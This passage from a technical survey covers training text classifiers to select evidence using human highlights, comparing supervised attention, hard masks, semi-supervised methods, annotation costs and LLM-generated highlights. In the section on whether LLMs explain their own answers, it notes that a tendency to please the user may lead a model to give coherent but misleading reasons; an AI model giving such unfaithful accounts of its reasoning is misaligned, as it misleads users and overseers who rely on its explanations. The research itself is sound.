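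Mathew and colleagues had already reported results consistent with this. They explained their HateXplain models with both LIME and attention. In the recurrent network, supervision raised the AUPRC of the attention weights by 0.198 but that of LIME's scores by only 0.035. In BERT, LIME's AUPRC fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.722. SRA supervises only one of 144 heads, so the network remains largely free to use other words. Eilertsen and colleagues did not check their supervised model with a second explanation method.

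These results seem to conflict with Zhong and colleagues' finding that trained attention is faithful. The studies used different networks, tasks and tests of faithfulness, so both could be correct. A developer who wants to present supervised attention as an explanation would need to test whether it is faithful in their particular model.

### Masks and attention on the same data

Few studies train both a hard mask and supervised attention on the same task. Pruthi and colleagues did so for film reviews, with 25,000 labelled training reviews and another 1,200 that also had highlights. A pipeline with a hard mask had an accuracy of 76.9% and a token F1 of 0.14. BERT with supervised attention had 93.2% and 0.43, and BERT with unsupervised attention had 93.1% and 0.28.

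The comparison between the pipeline and BERT is lopsided because the pipeline could learn only from the 1,200 reviews with highlights, while BERT also learned from the other 25,000. The pipeline also had to select whole sentences, although annotators had marked phrases. Its low scores show a practical advantage of attention supervision, since the classifier can still learn from texts that nobody has highlighted, but they don't show that masks are worse in general. The comparison between supervised and unsupervised attention is fairer, and there the highlights improved agreement with people without changing accuracy.

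| | Hard mask trained on highlights | Attention trained on highlights | Same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With the mask fixed, changing a dropped word cannot change the label | None, since any word can affect the label | Follows from the design |
| Agreement, film reviews | Token F1 of 0.14, selecting whole sentences | Token F1 of 0.43 | Yes, the same test reviews (Pruthi and colleagues) |
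| Agreement, other datasets | Token F1 of 0.41 on MultiRC and 0.81 on FEVER (ERASER pipeline) | Token F1 of 0.65 on HateXplain (SRA) | No |
| Accuracy, film reviews | 76.9% | 93.2% | The same test reviews, but very different amounts of training data |
| Accuracy compared with a BERT classifier trained on labels alone | 2.9 points higher on MultiRC (best hard-mask model of Carton and colleagues) | 0.6 points higher on HateXplain (SRA) | No |
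| Ease of training | Joint training needs a workaround for gradients and can collapse, while a pipeline needs highlights for every training text | Ordinary gradients, but the developer must choose the layer, head, loss and weight | No direct comparison |

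## Learning from a small fraction of annotated examples

Datasets often have many labelled texts but only a few with highlights. In the film-review data that Pruthi and colleagues used to compare masks with attention, 25,000 training reviews have only a label and another 1,200 also have highlights. A developer with such data wants to use the few highlighted texts to teach the selector what evidence looks like, and still get some use out of the rest.

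### Two ways to split the problem

Pruthi and colleagues start from the joint probability of the label $y$ and the highlight $h$, given the text $x$. It can be split in two ways:

$$p(y,h\mid x)=p(h\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,h)\approx p(h\mid x)\,p(y\mid h)$$

$$p(y,h\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(h\mid x,y)$$

The first line describes a select-then-predict model, which extracts the evidence and then classifies it. The last step in that line assumes that once the highlighted words are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. The second line describes a model that classifies the whole text first and then extracts evidence for that label.

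In a supervised pipeline, both factors of the first line need a highlight, so only the 1,200 highlighted reviews are of any use. In the second line, only the extraction factor needs one. If $n$ texts have labels and the first $m$ of them also have highlights, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(h_i\mid x_i,y_i)$$

and every label counts. The first order can use unhighlighted texts too, but it then has to treat the mask as unknown and search for a good one, with all the difficulties of training from labels alone.

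### A tagger that shares the classifier's encoder

For the extraction step, Pruthi and colleagues use a conditional random field (CRF), a model that tags a whole sequence at once. In simplified notation,

$$p(h\mid x,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\sum_t\big[s_y(h_t,x,t)+b(h_{t-1},h_t)\big]$$

Here $s_y$ scores the tag of each token, $b$ scores each pair of neighbouring tags, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible masks sum to 1. The pair scores help the tagger mark phrases. Suppose marking "boring" scores 2, marking "dreadfully" scores −0.5, and marking two neighbours adds 1. Marking "dreadfully boring" then scores 2.5, compared with 2 for "boring" alone, so the tagger marks both words.

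The tagger computes token scores from BERT's vectors. The same BERT also classifies the text, so the 25,000 labels help shape those vectors. The subscript on $s_y$ means that the tagger has separate weights for each label, so "brilliant" can score high in a review predicted to be positive and low in one predicted to be negative.

The second task in the study is detecting propaganda in single sentences from news articles. It has 10,800 training sentences, and 5% of them have marked words. Label scores are accuracy for film reviews and F1 for propaganda.

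| Method | Film reviews: label score | Film reviews: token F1 | Propaganda: label score | Propaganda: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised attention | 93.1 | 0.277 | 65.8 | 0.274 |
| Supervised attention | 93.2 | 0.431 | 67.1 | 0.342 |
| Tagger alone | – | 0.426 | – | 0.391 |
| Tagger and classifier sharing BERT | 93.3 | 0.454 | 64.1 | 0.415 |
| The same, tagger uses the predicted label | 93.2 | 0.463 | 64.9 | 0.412 |
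| The same, tagger uses the correct label | 93.3 | 0.468 | 64.9 | 0.450 |

Most of the improvement comes from the highlights. On film reviews, the tagger alone, which never trains on a label, scores 0.149 above unsupervised attention. Sharing BERT with the classifier adds 0.028, and using the predicted label adds another 0.009.

On propaganda, the predicted label doesn't help the tagger, because the classifier is so often wrong. The correct label would help a good deal, because sentences without propaganda have no marked words, and a tagger given the correct label could leave them unmarked.

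With fewer than about 100 highlighted film reviews, supervised attention did best. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to its having no new parameters to train. Above that number, the shared tagger and classifier did better. On propaganda, their methods did best at every number of annotations.

The classifier in the best-performing order reads the full text, so the model is no longer faithful by construction. Pruthi and colleagues accept this because they want evidence for checking the label, not for explaining the model.

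### Thirty-five highlights

UNIREX, whose classifier also reads the full text, needs few highlights. Chan and colleagues trained it on SST with highlights for only 0.5% of the training snippets, about 35 of 6,920. AUPRC was around 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when every snippet had a highlight. Random scores give 0.45 on this dataset, so the 35 highlighted snippets produced roughly three quarters of the improvement over random that the full set did. Results on CoS-E were similar.

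Oversampling highlighted snippets probably helps, since most training batches would otherwise contain none. Chan and colleagues fill half of each batch with highlighted snippets and apply the highlight loss only to that half. Every unhighlighted snippet appears once per pass through the data, so with 35 highlights, each highlighted snippet appears nearly 200 times.

However, SST may be an unusually easy case. Its highlights are derived from sentiment ratings of phrases, and a pretrained language model already encodes much about which phrases express sentiment, so a few examples may be enough to train it to mark them. The trained selector also matters, since Chan and colleagues found that training a classifier's gradients on highlights did not improve AUPRC at any of the amounts they tried. The experiment measured only agreement with people, so it is unknown whether rationales learned from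 35 highlights are as faithful as those learned from thousands.

### Few highlights with a hard mask

Paranjape and colleagues adapted their bottleneck model to partial highlights while still hiding unselected sentences from the predictor. They replace the penalty on length with a highlight loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log q(y\mid z\odot x)\big]-\gamma\sum_j h_j\log p_j$$

As before, $p_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, and $h_j$ is 1 if an annotator marked it. A text without highlights can still train both modules through the first term. The second term penalises only missed evidence, so it would be lowest if the selector kept every sentence. But at test time the model keeps a fixed share of the sentences, so only their ranking by $p_j$ matters.

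The table shows what highlights for 25% of the training texts added. The pipeline had highlights for all of them.

| Dataset | Label F1: no highlights | Label F1: 25% | Label F1: classifier on full text | Token F1: no highlights | Token F1: 25% | Token F1: pipeline, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.781 |
| MultiRC | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 0.249 | 0.540 | 0.412 |
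| Movie Reviews | 84.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 0.275 | 0.282 | 0.162 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 0.128 | 0.192 | 0.184 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.108 | 0.548 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, the model nearly matched a classifier that reads the full text when trained with a quarter of the highlights, and adding more helped less and less. On MultiRC, it also agreed with human annotators more than the pipeline did with four times as many highlights. The case for using few highlights is weak on the other three datasets. On Movie Reviews, agreement barely changed and stayed below 0.351, the score for selecting the whole text. On BoolQ, highlights improved agreement but lowered the label score. On Evidence Inference, preprocessing again hurt the results because it often discards the evidence before it reaches the selector.

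A quarter is also not a small number in absolute terms. It means about 6,000 highlighted examples in MultiRC and 24,000 in FEVER.

### An entailment model as the teacher

Another option is to borrow knowledge from a related task. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, use a model that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They use it to mark evidence in texts that no person has highlighted, in three steps:

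1. They turn a small set of human highlights, 10% of the total, into entailment examples. A highlighted sentence entails a supported claim and contradicts a refuted one, and every unhighlighted sentence is neutral. They fine-tune the entailment model on these.
2. The entailment model judges every sentence of every training text. A sentence counts as evidence if it entails a claim labelled as supported, or contradicts a claim labelled as refuted.
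3. The selector trains on these machine-made marks and never sees a human highlight.

For example, one claim is that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than \$1 million on its opening day. A sentence in the text gives the day's takings as \$20.3 million, which entails the claim, so step 2 marks the sentence as evidence.

| Dataset | Sentence F1: entailment marks | Sentence F1: all human highlights | Accuracy: entailment marks | Accuracy: all human highlights | Accuracy: full text |
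|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.801 | 0.834 | 93.7% | 90.1% | 93.0% |
| MultiRC | 0.564 | 0.641 | 72.5% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| BoolQ | 0.296 | 0.760 | 67.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The method works best on FEVER, where a single sentence can often verify or refute a claim. It works badly on BoolQ, where annotators highlight a passage of up to six sentences. Some of those sentences look irrelevant on their own, so the entailment model labels them neutral, and the selector marks only about a fifth as much text as the annotators did. The problem is milder on MultiRC, where it arises because the evidence sentences often determine the answer only in combination.

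The few human highlights are essential. When Yeo and colleagues skipped step 1, agreement with people fell by around 60% on MultiRC and BoolQ, largely because the entailment model counted a sentence as support for a claim when the two merely shared a name. Adding more highlights made little difference. Raising the share of annotated examples from 10% to 50% improved sentence F1 on MultiRC only from 0.564 to 0.580.

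They also put a decoy at the start of each text, such as "manchester archer was a songwriter who played mandolin" for a claim that Earl Scruggs played the banjo. On FEVER, their selector picked the decoy 32% of the time, compared with 55% for a selector trained on all the human highlights and 100% for the bottleneck model trained on 25% of them. On MultiRC, their selector did barely better than the fully supervised one (67% compared with 68%).

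The paper's comparison with the bottleneck is less reliable on agreement with human annotations. Yeo and colleagues list the published bottleneck scores as sentence F1, but they are token F1. Their own run of the bottleneck on FEVER scored 0.384, compared with the published 0.639, and the different measure may not explain the whole gap. They assume faithfulness from the design and did not test it.

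### When labels are scarce too

In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) consider a harder setting, in which only 100 texts per class have a label and a highlight, and the rest have neither. A BERT model, the teacher, trains on the annotated texts and predicts labels and highlights for the rest. A second model, the student, trains on those predictions, giving more weight to the ones the teacher was confident about. The student then becomes the next teacher, trains on the annotated texts, and the cycle repeats.

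Extra losses train the student to reproduce the teacher's label from the rationale alone, to be as uncertain as possible without the rationale, and to select short, unbroken passages. If the first loss is used alone, the student can satisfy it by keeping the whole text. On film reviews, a student trained with that loss but no length penalty had 93% recall and 22% precision.

| Dataset | Label F1: labels only | Label F1: labels and highlights | Label F1: self-training | Token F1: labels and highlights | Token F1: self-training |
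|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 82 | 82 | 86 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| e-SNLI | 59 | 61 | 67 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| FEVER | 69 | 70 | 74 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| BoolQ | 52 | 56 | 61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Evidence Inference | 41 | 41 | 43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Self-training improved the labels on all five datasets, but it isn't clear how much the highlights contributed. Adding highlights without self-training raised the average label score only from 61 to 62. Self-training with highlights raised it to 66, but Bhat and colleagues do not compare this with self-training on labels alone, which might have gained as much from the unlabelled texts.

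The rationales are less dependable than the labels. Agreement on Evidence Inference fell under self-training. On FEVER, it was lower with a quarter of the training data annotated (0.39) than with 200 texts annotated (0.51), although more annotation should help. On most datasets, the rationales also began to drift after about 10 rounds, as mistakes carried over from each teacher to the next, while label accuracy took 12 to 15 rounds to settle. A developer who stopped training when the labels were best could therefore end up with worse rationales. The final model can read the full text, so its design also doesn't guarantee that its rationales are faithful. Bhat and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a poor rationale then harms the prediction less.

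### Which texts to highlight

A developer with a limited budget also has to decide which texts to annotate. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied this choice for classifiers that read the whole text. They added a loss that pushes the classifier's gradient-based token scores towards the human highlights, much as attention supervision does with attention weights. They wanted the classifier to predict labels more accurately, especially on kinds of text it had not trained on.

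The models were trained on SST, with highlights on a varying share of the snippets. "Chosen" refers to the snippets in which no word stood out, meaning that an ordinary classifier's top word scores were lower than in other snippets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Highlights used | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
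| 5%, random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 5%, chosen | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 50%, random | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 50%, chosen | 93.2 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| All | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Highlights made no difference on SST itself. On the other three datasets, about 350 well-chosen highlights did as well as all 6,920. Some of these gaps could be noise, since accuracy on Movie Reviews without highlights had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across seeds.

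Highlighting 50% of the snippets surprisingly gave worse results than highlighting 5%. The paper's appendix suggests that in the runs with partial highlights, the highlighted snippets contributed only the highlight loss and the others only the label loss. If so, highlighting half of the snippets removed half of the labels from training, which could explain the worse results. It would also explain why highlighting the 50% that the classifier found hardest cut accuracy on SST to 87.1%. Keeping both losses for highlighted texts might prevent this decline.

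Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing human highlights with automatic ones. They merged two published lists of sentiment words and treated every listed word in a snippet as highlighted. This did slightly better than human highlights on Amazon (92.0% vs. 91.3%), Yelp (94.1% vs. 93.3%) and Movie Reviews (95.8% vs. 94.8%). Word lists suit sentiment because the evidence for it is largely vocabulary, but no list could identify the sentences needed to answer a question such as how many friends Susan called.

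A list can also name words to ignore. One experiment on hate speech detection used a list of group names, such as "Muslim" and "gay", that classifiers tend to treat as signs of hate. A loss that only required the other words to rank above these reduced the differences between groups in the rate of false alarms by about half. Accuracy barely changed on two of the three test sets and rose from 89.4% to 92.8% on the third, a collection of posts from Gab. Four other losses using the same list made the differences larger.

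### Highlights or more labels?

Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowdworkers. Labelling a text took 141 seconds on average, highlighting the evidence in a text whose label was given took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. Doing both therefore took nearly twice as long as labelling alone, which agrees with Bao and colleagues' estimate. This casts some doubt on Zaidan and colleagues' expectation that highlighting takes little extra work once someone has read the text, since doing the two tasks together took no less time than doing them separately. However, Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews were much longer than SST's snippets, so reading would have been a larger part of the job.

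Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled SST snippets and compared three ways to use more annotation time: highlighting those snippets, labelling new ones, or labelling and highlighting new ones. With up to five hours, highlighting the existing snippets gave the best accuracy on all three outside datasets. On those datasets, half an hour of highlighting did about as well as 24 hours of labelling. With more time, highlighting alone stopped helping, and labelling and highlighting new snippets did better than only labelling them.

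In the paper's comparison, an hour of annotation yields 98 highlights or 77 labels. Both figures are three times what the measured times allow, perhaps because they assume three people working in parallel, but their ratio is right. At that rate, all 1,000 snippets would have highlights after about ten hours, so the gains from highlighting alone were bound to level off. The comparison also used the highlights included in SST rather than the crowdworkers' highlights, which might have differed in quality.

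The balance would probably shift for long documents. In ERASER, marking all the evidence in one clinical trial report took an average of 31 minutes, so an annotator could finish about two reports in an hour.

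## Highlights produced by language models in place of human ones

Large language models can highlight text far more cheaply than people can, so developers have started to use their highlights where human ones are missing. These highlights might replace human ones, explain the language model's own answer, or train a selector. Each use needs its own evidence, because a plausible highlight may not be faithful.

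### Turning generated text into a mask

Unlike a selector built on an encoder such as BERT, which scores every input token, a generative language model only writes new text. A program then has to find the input tokens that text refers to. The developer's prompt typically contains the input text, the label and an instruction to list the shortest excerpts that justify the label. For the birthday-party passage, the model might return "called all of her friends" and "she has five friends". The program searches the passage for those strings and sets the mask to one wherever it finds them.

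Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compare quoting the chosen spans with two other methods: copying out the whole text with tags around the spans, and giving the positions where each span starts and ends. Language models do none of the three reliably. When they copy text, they tend to correct typos and tidy up spacing. In one test, Llama 3.3 returned "Saint-Gaudens" for a text that contained "Saint - Gaudens", which a plain string search would miss. To give positions, models have to count characters, although they receive text as tokens. A quoted span can also be ambiguous, since a word like "friends" may occur several times.

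The table shows Llama 3.3's F1, based on overlapping characters, for two tasks. The first is finding the names of people, places and organisations. The second is finding a word pattern only where a certain word does or doesn't appear next to it, in texts designed to test repeated spans.

| What the model writes | Names | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, with tags | 0.828 | 0.795 |
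| Character positions | 0.277 | 0.366 |
| Character positions, with positions printed in the input | 0.700 | 0.844 |
| Quoted spans | 0.817 | 0.485 |
| Quoted spans, with the number of the occurrence | 0.816 | 0.865 |
| Quoted spans, forced to be verbatim | 0.798 | 0.474 |

Tagging was the most consistent method across the study's tasks, but it requires the model to write out the entire text. For an average Evidence Inference article, the model would output about 4,800 tokens to mark a passage of about 60.

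The last row uses a decoder that makes the model copy spans exactly from the input. When the model starts a span, the decoder blocks every token that doesn't occur in the input. After "called" in "she called all of her friends", the model can write only "all" or end the span. Every span therefore exists in the input, but it may not be the right one. The decoder slightly lowered Llama 3.3's score for names, but it raised a smaller Mistral model's F1 for finding grammatical errors from 0.155 to 0.230.

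Without such a constraint, models can often fail to copy text correctly. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) asked open models to find the smallest parts of a text that support a claim in Czech or Slovak. The worst model, Mixtral, gave invalid output for 61.8% of the 186 texts.

Models also mark too many or too few words. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) therefore told the model how many words the annotator had marked. This usually improved agreement, but a developer wouldn't have that number for a text that nobody has highlighted. Even when given the number, the models sometimes returned the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text.

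Detailed instructions help models, much as they help human annotators. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark factual errors in short generated texts such as weather forecasts. Leaving out the detailed guidelines cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples raised Llama's score to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek's to 0.21, so the best prompt may depend on the model.

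### How well they match human highlights

Fayyaz and colleagues gave each model the correct label and asked for the words that justify it. MedicalBios, one of their three datasets, contains short biographies labelled by medical occupation. The table shows token F1 against human highlights.

| Source of the highlight | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, as many as the annotator marked | 0.265 | 0.339 | 0.220 |
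| Llama 3 (8B), free to choose the number | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3 (8B), told the number | 0.431 | 0.288 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, free to choose the number | 0.514 | 0.295 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told the number | 0.525 | 0.432 | 0.608 |

On FEVER, only GPT-4 Turbo clearly beat randomly chosen words, and only when it was given the number of words to mark. On e-SNLI, even its score was well below the 0.80 that human annotators reach. In one e-SNLI pair, five children are playing in the first sentence and ten in the second. The annotator marked "Five" and "ten", while GPT-4 Turbo marked "children" and "ten", omitting one of the two conflicting numbers.

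Those models are now old, but later studies also find that agreement depends heavily on the task. Brandl and Eberle tested four newer open models and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa. Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film-review snippets. On news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 and was higher for warning signs with obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime, than for vaguer ones, such as abuse of vulnerability. It was only 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change, but the human annotators also agreed poorly with each other on those claims, at 0.36.

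A model can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. In the Czech and Slovak study, two annotators had a token F1 of 0.48 against each other, while the best two models scored 0.55 and 0.56 against one of them. But Jarolím and colleagues could score only valid outputs, and a model may fail to produce them more often on harder texts. Every model also matched the highlights from one annotation tool better than those from the other, so a score can partly reflect how the annotators worked.

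*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people marking translation errors still agree with each other significantly better than models agree with them. Models must choose where each error span begins and ends, just as they must when highlighting evidence for a label.

### Offensive terms that models miss

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for hate speech detection with human highlights for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English texts. One Hindi post translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotator marked the words for feeling offended, dogs and barking. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral all marked the word for dogs but missed the other two, which Rehman and colleagues describe as very offensive in Hindi. They suggest that models overlook the social and cultural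 side of less-resourced languages.

The benchmark's proposed method, also called X-MuTeST, combines human and model highlights. It trains a classifier's attention on the human highlights for three epochs, then replaces that target with scores computed from the classifier's own predictions for single words, pairs and triples. Llama 3.1's highlights are used only in the final explanation, which is the union of the words Llama marks and the classifier's top-scoring words.

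The table shows token F1 against the human highlights. The classifier rows use the word-group scores and the encoder that Rehman and colleagues chose for each language.

| Source of the highlight | Telugu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.389 | 0.394 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.515 | 0.426 | 0.400 |
| Mistral | 0.345 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Classifier trained on labels only | 0.558 | 0.395 | 0.393 |
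| Classifier also trained on human highlights | 0.575 | 0.401 | 0.474 |
| Full method, with Llama's words added | 0.623 | 0.434 | 0.513 |

The Hindi example suggests a larger gap than the averages do. Llama 3.1 matched the Hindi highlights slightly better than the classifier trained on human highlights. The full method was best in all three languages, but it differs from the method in the row above in both the second training stage and the added words, so the gain can't be credited to Llama alone. In Hindi, adding the classifier's words to those from Llama raised token F1 only from 0.426 to 0.434 and lowered span F1 from 0.306 to 0.267.

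The HateXplain results suggest that human highlights are still useful. The full method had a token F1 of 0.587 and a span F1 of 0.314, while Supervised Rational Attention, which uses human highlights and no language model, scored 0.651 and 0.539.

### Do they explain the model's own answer?

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt a language model's explanation of its own answer. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and bias or a tendency to please the user may lead the model to give a coherent but misleading reason.

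Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by masking the words that a model had highlighted and counting how often its answer changed. On e-SNLI and FEVER, the test was at first meaningless for Mistral and Llama 2, which favoured one label so strongly that they gave nearly the same answers even when every word was masked. After fine-tuning on the task, the models' answers depended on the text. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned models' e-SNLI answers that changed when the highlighted words were masked.

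| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own highlight | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Random words | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Human highlight | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

For two of the three models, masking random words had more effect than masking the words the model had highlighted. Human highlights, made without reference to these models, identified the words the models depended on much better. The test is somewhat unfair to the models' own highlights, since a highlighted word that isn't in the text can't be masked, which may leave fewer words masked.

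Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion. In their tests, masking a model's own highlight reduced its confidence at least as much as masking a human one, especially for the first few tokens. But they considered only correct answers and masked the highlighted tokens in the order that lowered the model's confidence most. The effect was weaker when they masked the same tokens in random order. Their result shows that the highlights contained some influential words, but the highlights may also have included many unimportant ones.

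When a language model's highlights serve only to train a selector, the highlighted words should be good evidence for the label. Whether they explain the language model's own answer makes no difference, because the predictor in a select-then-predict model never receives that answer.

### An annotation procedure with 30 examples per dataset

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, describe how to produce such highlights in bulk. Their method explains a classifier by replacing words with fluent alternatives, and they needed highlighted texts to develop it. SST-2, a version of the film-review snippets, and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, had no word-level highlights in the form they needed. They worked in three stages:

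1. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to highlight HateXplain posts and compared the results with the human highlights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable.
2. People marked 30 examples from each new dataset. With these as a guide, the team wrote seven prompts that asked the model to predict the label, highlight the words that justify it and explain briefly, then kept the best prompt.
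3. The model highlighted the training texts. The team discarded every text for which the model's label differed from the dataset's, and spot-checked the rest for incoherent highlights.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.69 on SST-2 (sentiment) and 0.81 on CoLA (grammar). GPT-3.5 had 0.60 and 0.37, so the choice of model mattered far more for grammar than for sentiment. The scores may be slightly high, because the team apparently chose the prompt using the same human-marked examples.

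The procedure produced highlights for 8,397 training texts. Joshi and colleagues found that crowdworkers took 110 seconds per text, so one person would need about 257 hours to highlight the same number. Mihaila and colleagues don't report the cost of the model's highlights, but they stopped at about 6,000 SST-2 texts to limit it. Kasner and colleagues found that annotations by models cost a fraction of those by people.

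### Training on model highlights

*Learning to Explain*, by the same first author, used these highlights to train ExpNet, a small network that takes the attention weights from the last layer of a trained BERT classifier and estimates whether each token belongs in the highlight. In one experiment, *Learning to Explain* trained ExpNet only on Claude's highlights for sentiment and grammar, then tested it on human highlights of hate speech. ExpNet's token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best existing explanation method and 0.293 for random selection.

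A scorer can learn something about human evidence from a language model's highlights, even for a task it has not trained on. The size of ExpNet's advantage is less certain, because the other explanation methods had to mark nine tokens in every post, while ExpNet could vary the number. Some gradient-based methods were slightly better than ExpNet at ranking highlighted tokens above the rest, a measure that doesn't depend on how many tokens a method marks. HateXplain is also an easy test, since even training on random highlights gave good token F1 in Muscato and colleagues' experiments.

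The ExpNet experiment also can't establish whether model highlights are as good as human ones. ExpNet is not a hard selector, and it leaves the classifier unchanged, so the experiment couldn't show any effect on label accuracy. The experiment has no comparison model trained on human highlights of the same sentiment and grammar texts.

A controlled comparison would train one selector on human highlights and an identical one on a language model's highlights of the same texts, then test both on new human highlights and report label accuracy and total cost. Such comparisons are scarce, and neither *Learning to Explain* nor *X-MuTeST* includes one.

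The closest evidence comes from other automatic sources. Yeo and colleagues' entailment model provided good supervision on FEVER but not on BoolQ, and Joshi and colleagues' word lists could replace human highlights for sentiment. Both successes came from tasks where the evidence is easy to recognise. Matching the label accuracy achieved with human highlights is also a modest target, since Kamp and colleagues found that even human highlights improve it inconsistently.

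### Objections to the substitution

A language model that receives the label with the text will look for words that justify the label. If the dataset wrongly labels a mild post as hate speech, the model can still find a word to mark, and the selector then learns to treat that word as evidence of hate speech. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible reason is not proof of what produced a decision. It adds that people also give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched. Many human annotators were also explaining labels they had been given, so the same objection applies to much of the human data.

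Asking the model to predict the label first, as Mihaila and colleagues did, removes the worst cases, but it also removes texts that are difficult for the model, which may be where supervision would help a selector most. Llama 3.1 chose the right label for only 52% of posts in the Hindi test data, so the same filter would discard nearly half of them.

A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose annotators overlook the insulting use of "bark" in a random 30% of the posts where it occurs. Cross-entropy then trains the selector to give the word a value of about 0.7, and it still selects the word. If a language model fails to mark the word in every post, the best value is 0, and more training texts only push the selector closer to it. Combining several models may not help, since three models missed the same two terms in the Hindi example. People have systematic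 habits too, especially when one person marks a whole dataset, but a developer can recruit annotators from different backgrounds.

Calibration against human highlights can reveal such gaps if the human sample includes cases where they occur. Thirty examples are enough to show that a model marks whole sentences where people mark words, but they are unlikely to include many idioms that the model doesn't recognise as insults.

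When the same model highlights both the training and the test texts, the benchmark favours selectors that reproduce that model's highlighting patterns, including its mistakes. People should therefore highlight the test texts from scratch. *LIME-LLM* is unclear about whether this happened, because its main text describes two people labelling the SST-2 and CoLA test texts independently, while its appendix describes them verifying a language model's highlights. Someone who checks existing highlights will probably leave acceptable ones in place, which would raise both the agreement between the two people and the score of any system trained on that model's highlights. The HateXplain test avoids this problem because people made its highlights.

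A human-marked test set can be small, but a very small one makes results uncertain. *Learning to Explain* tested ExpNet on 161 CoLA sentences. ExpNet's F1 was 0.468 with a margin of error of 0.079, almost as large as its 0.081 lead over random selection.

A further doubt is that a language model may have trained on public datasets. Brandl and Eberle acknowledge that their models probably trained on the English film-review snippets and could have seen the human highlights too. If so, calibrating on a public dataset such as HateXplain could make a model look more reliable than it would be on new text. Kasner and colleagues guarded against this by generating new texts from freshly downloaded data and paying crowdworkers to annotate them. Models could still match the agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, so familiarity with old benchmarks doesn't account for all of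 their ability to mark spans. However, that task was finding factual errors, so a developer who wants evidence for labels would need to repeat the check on new texts from their own task.
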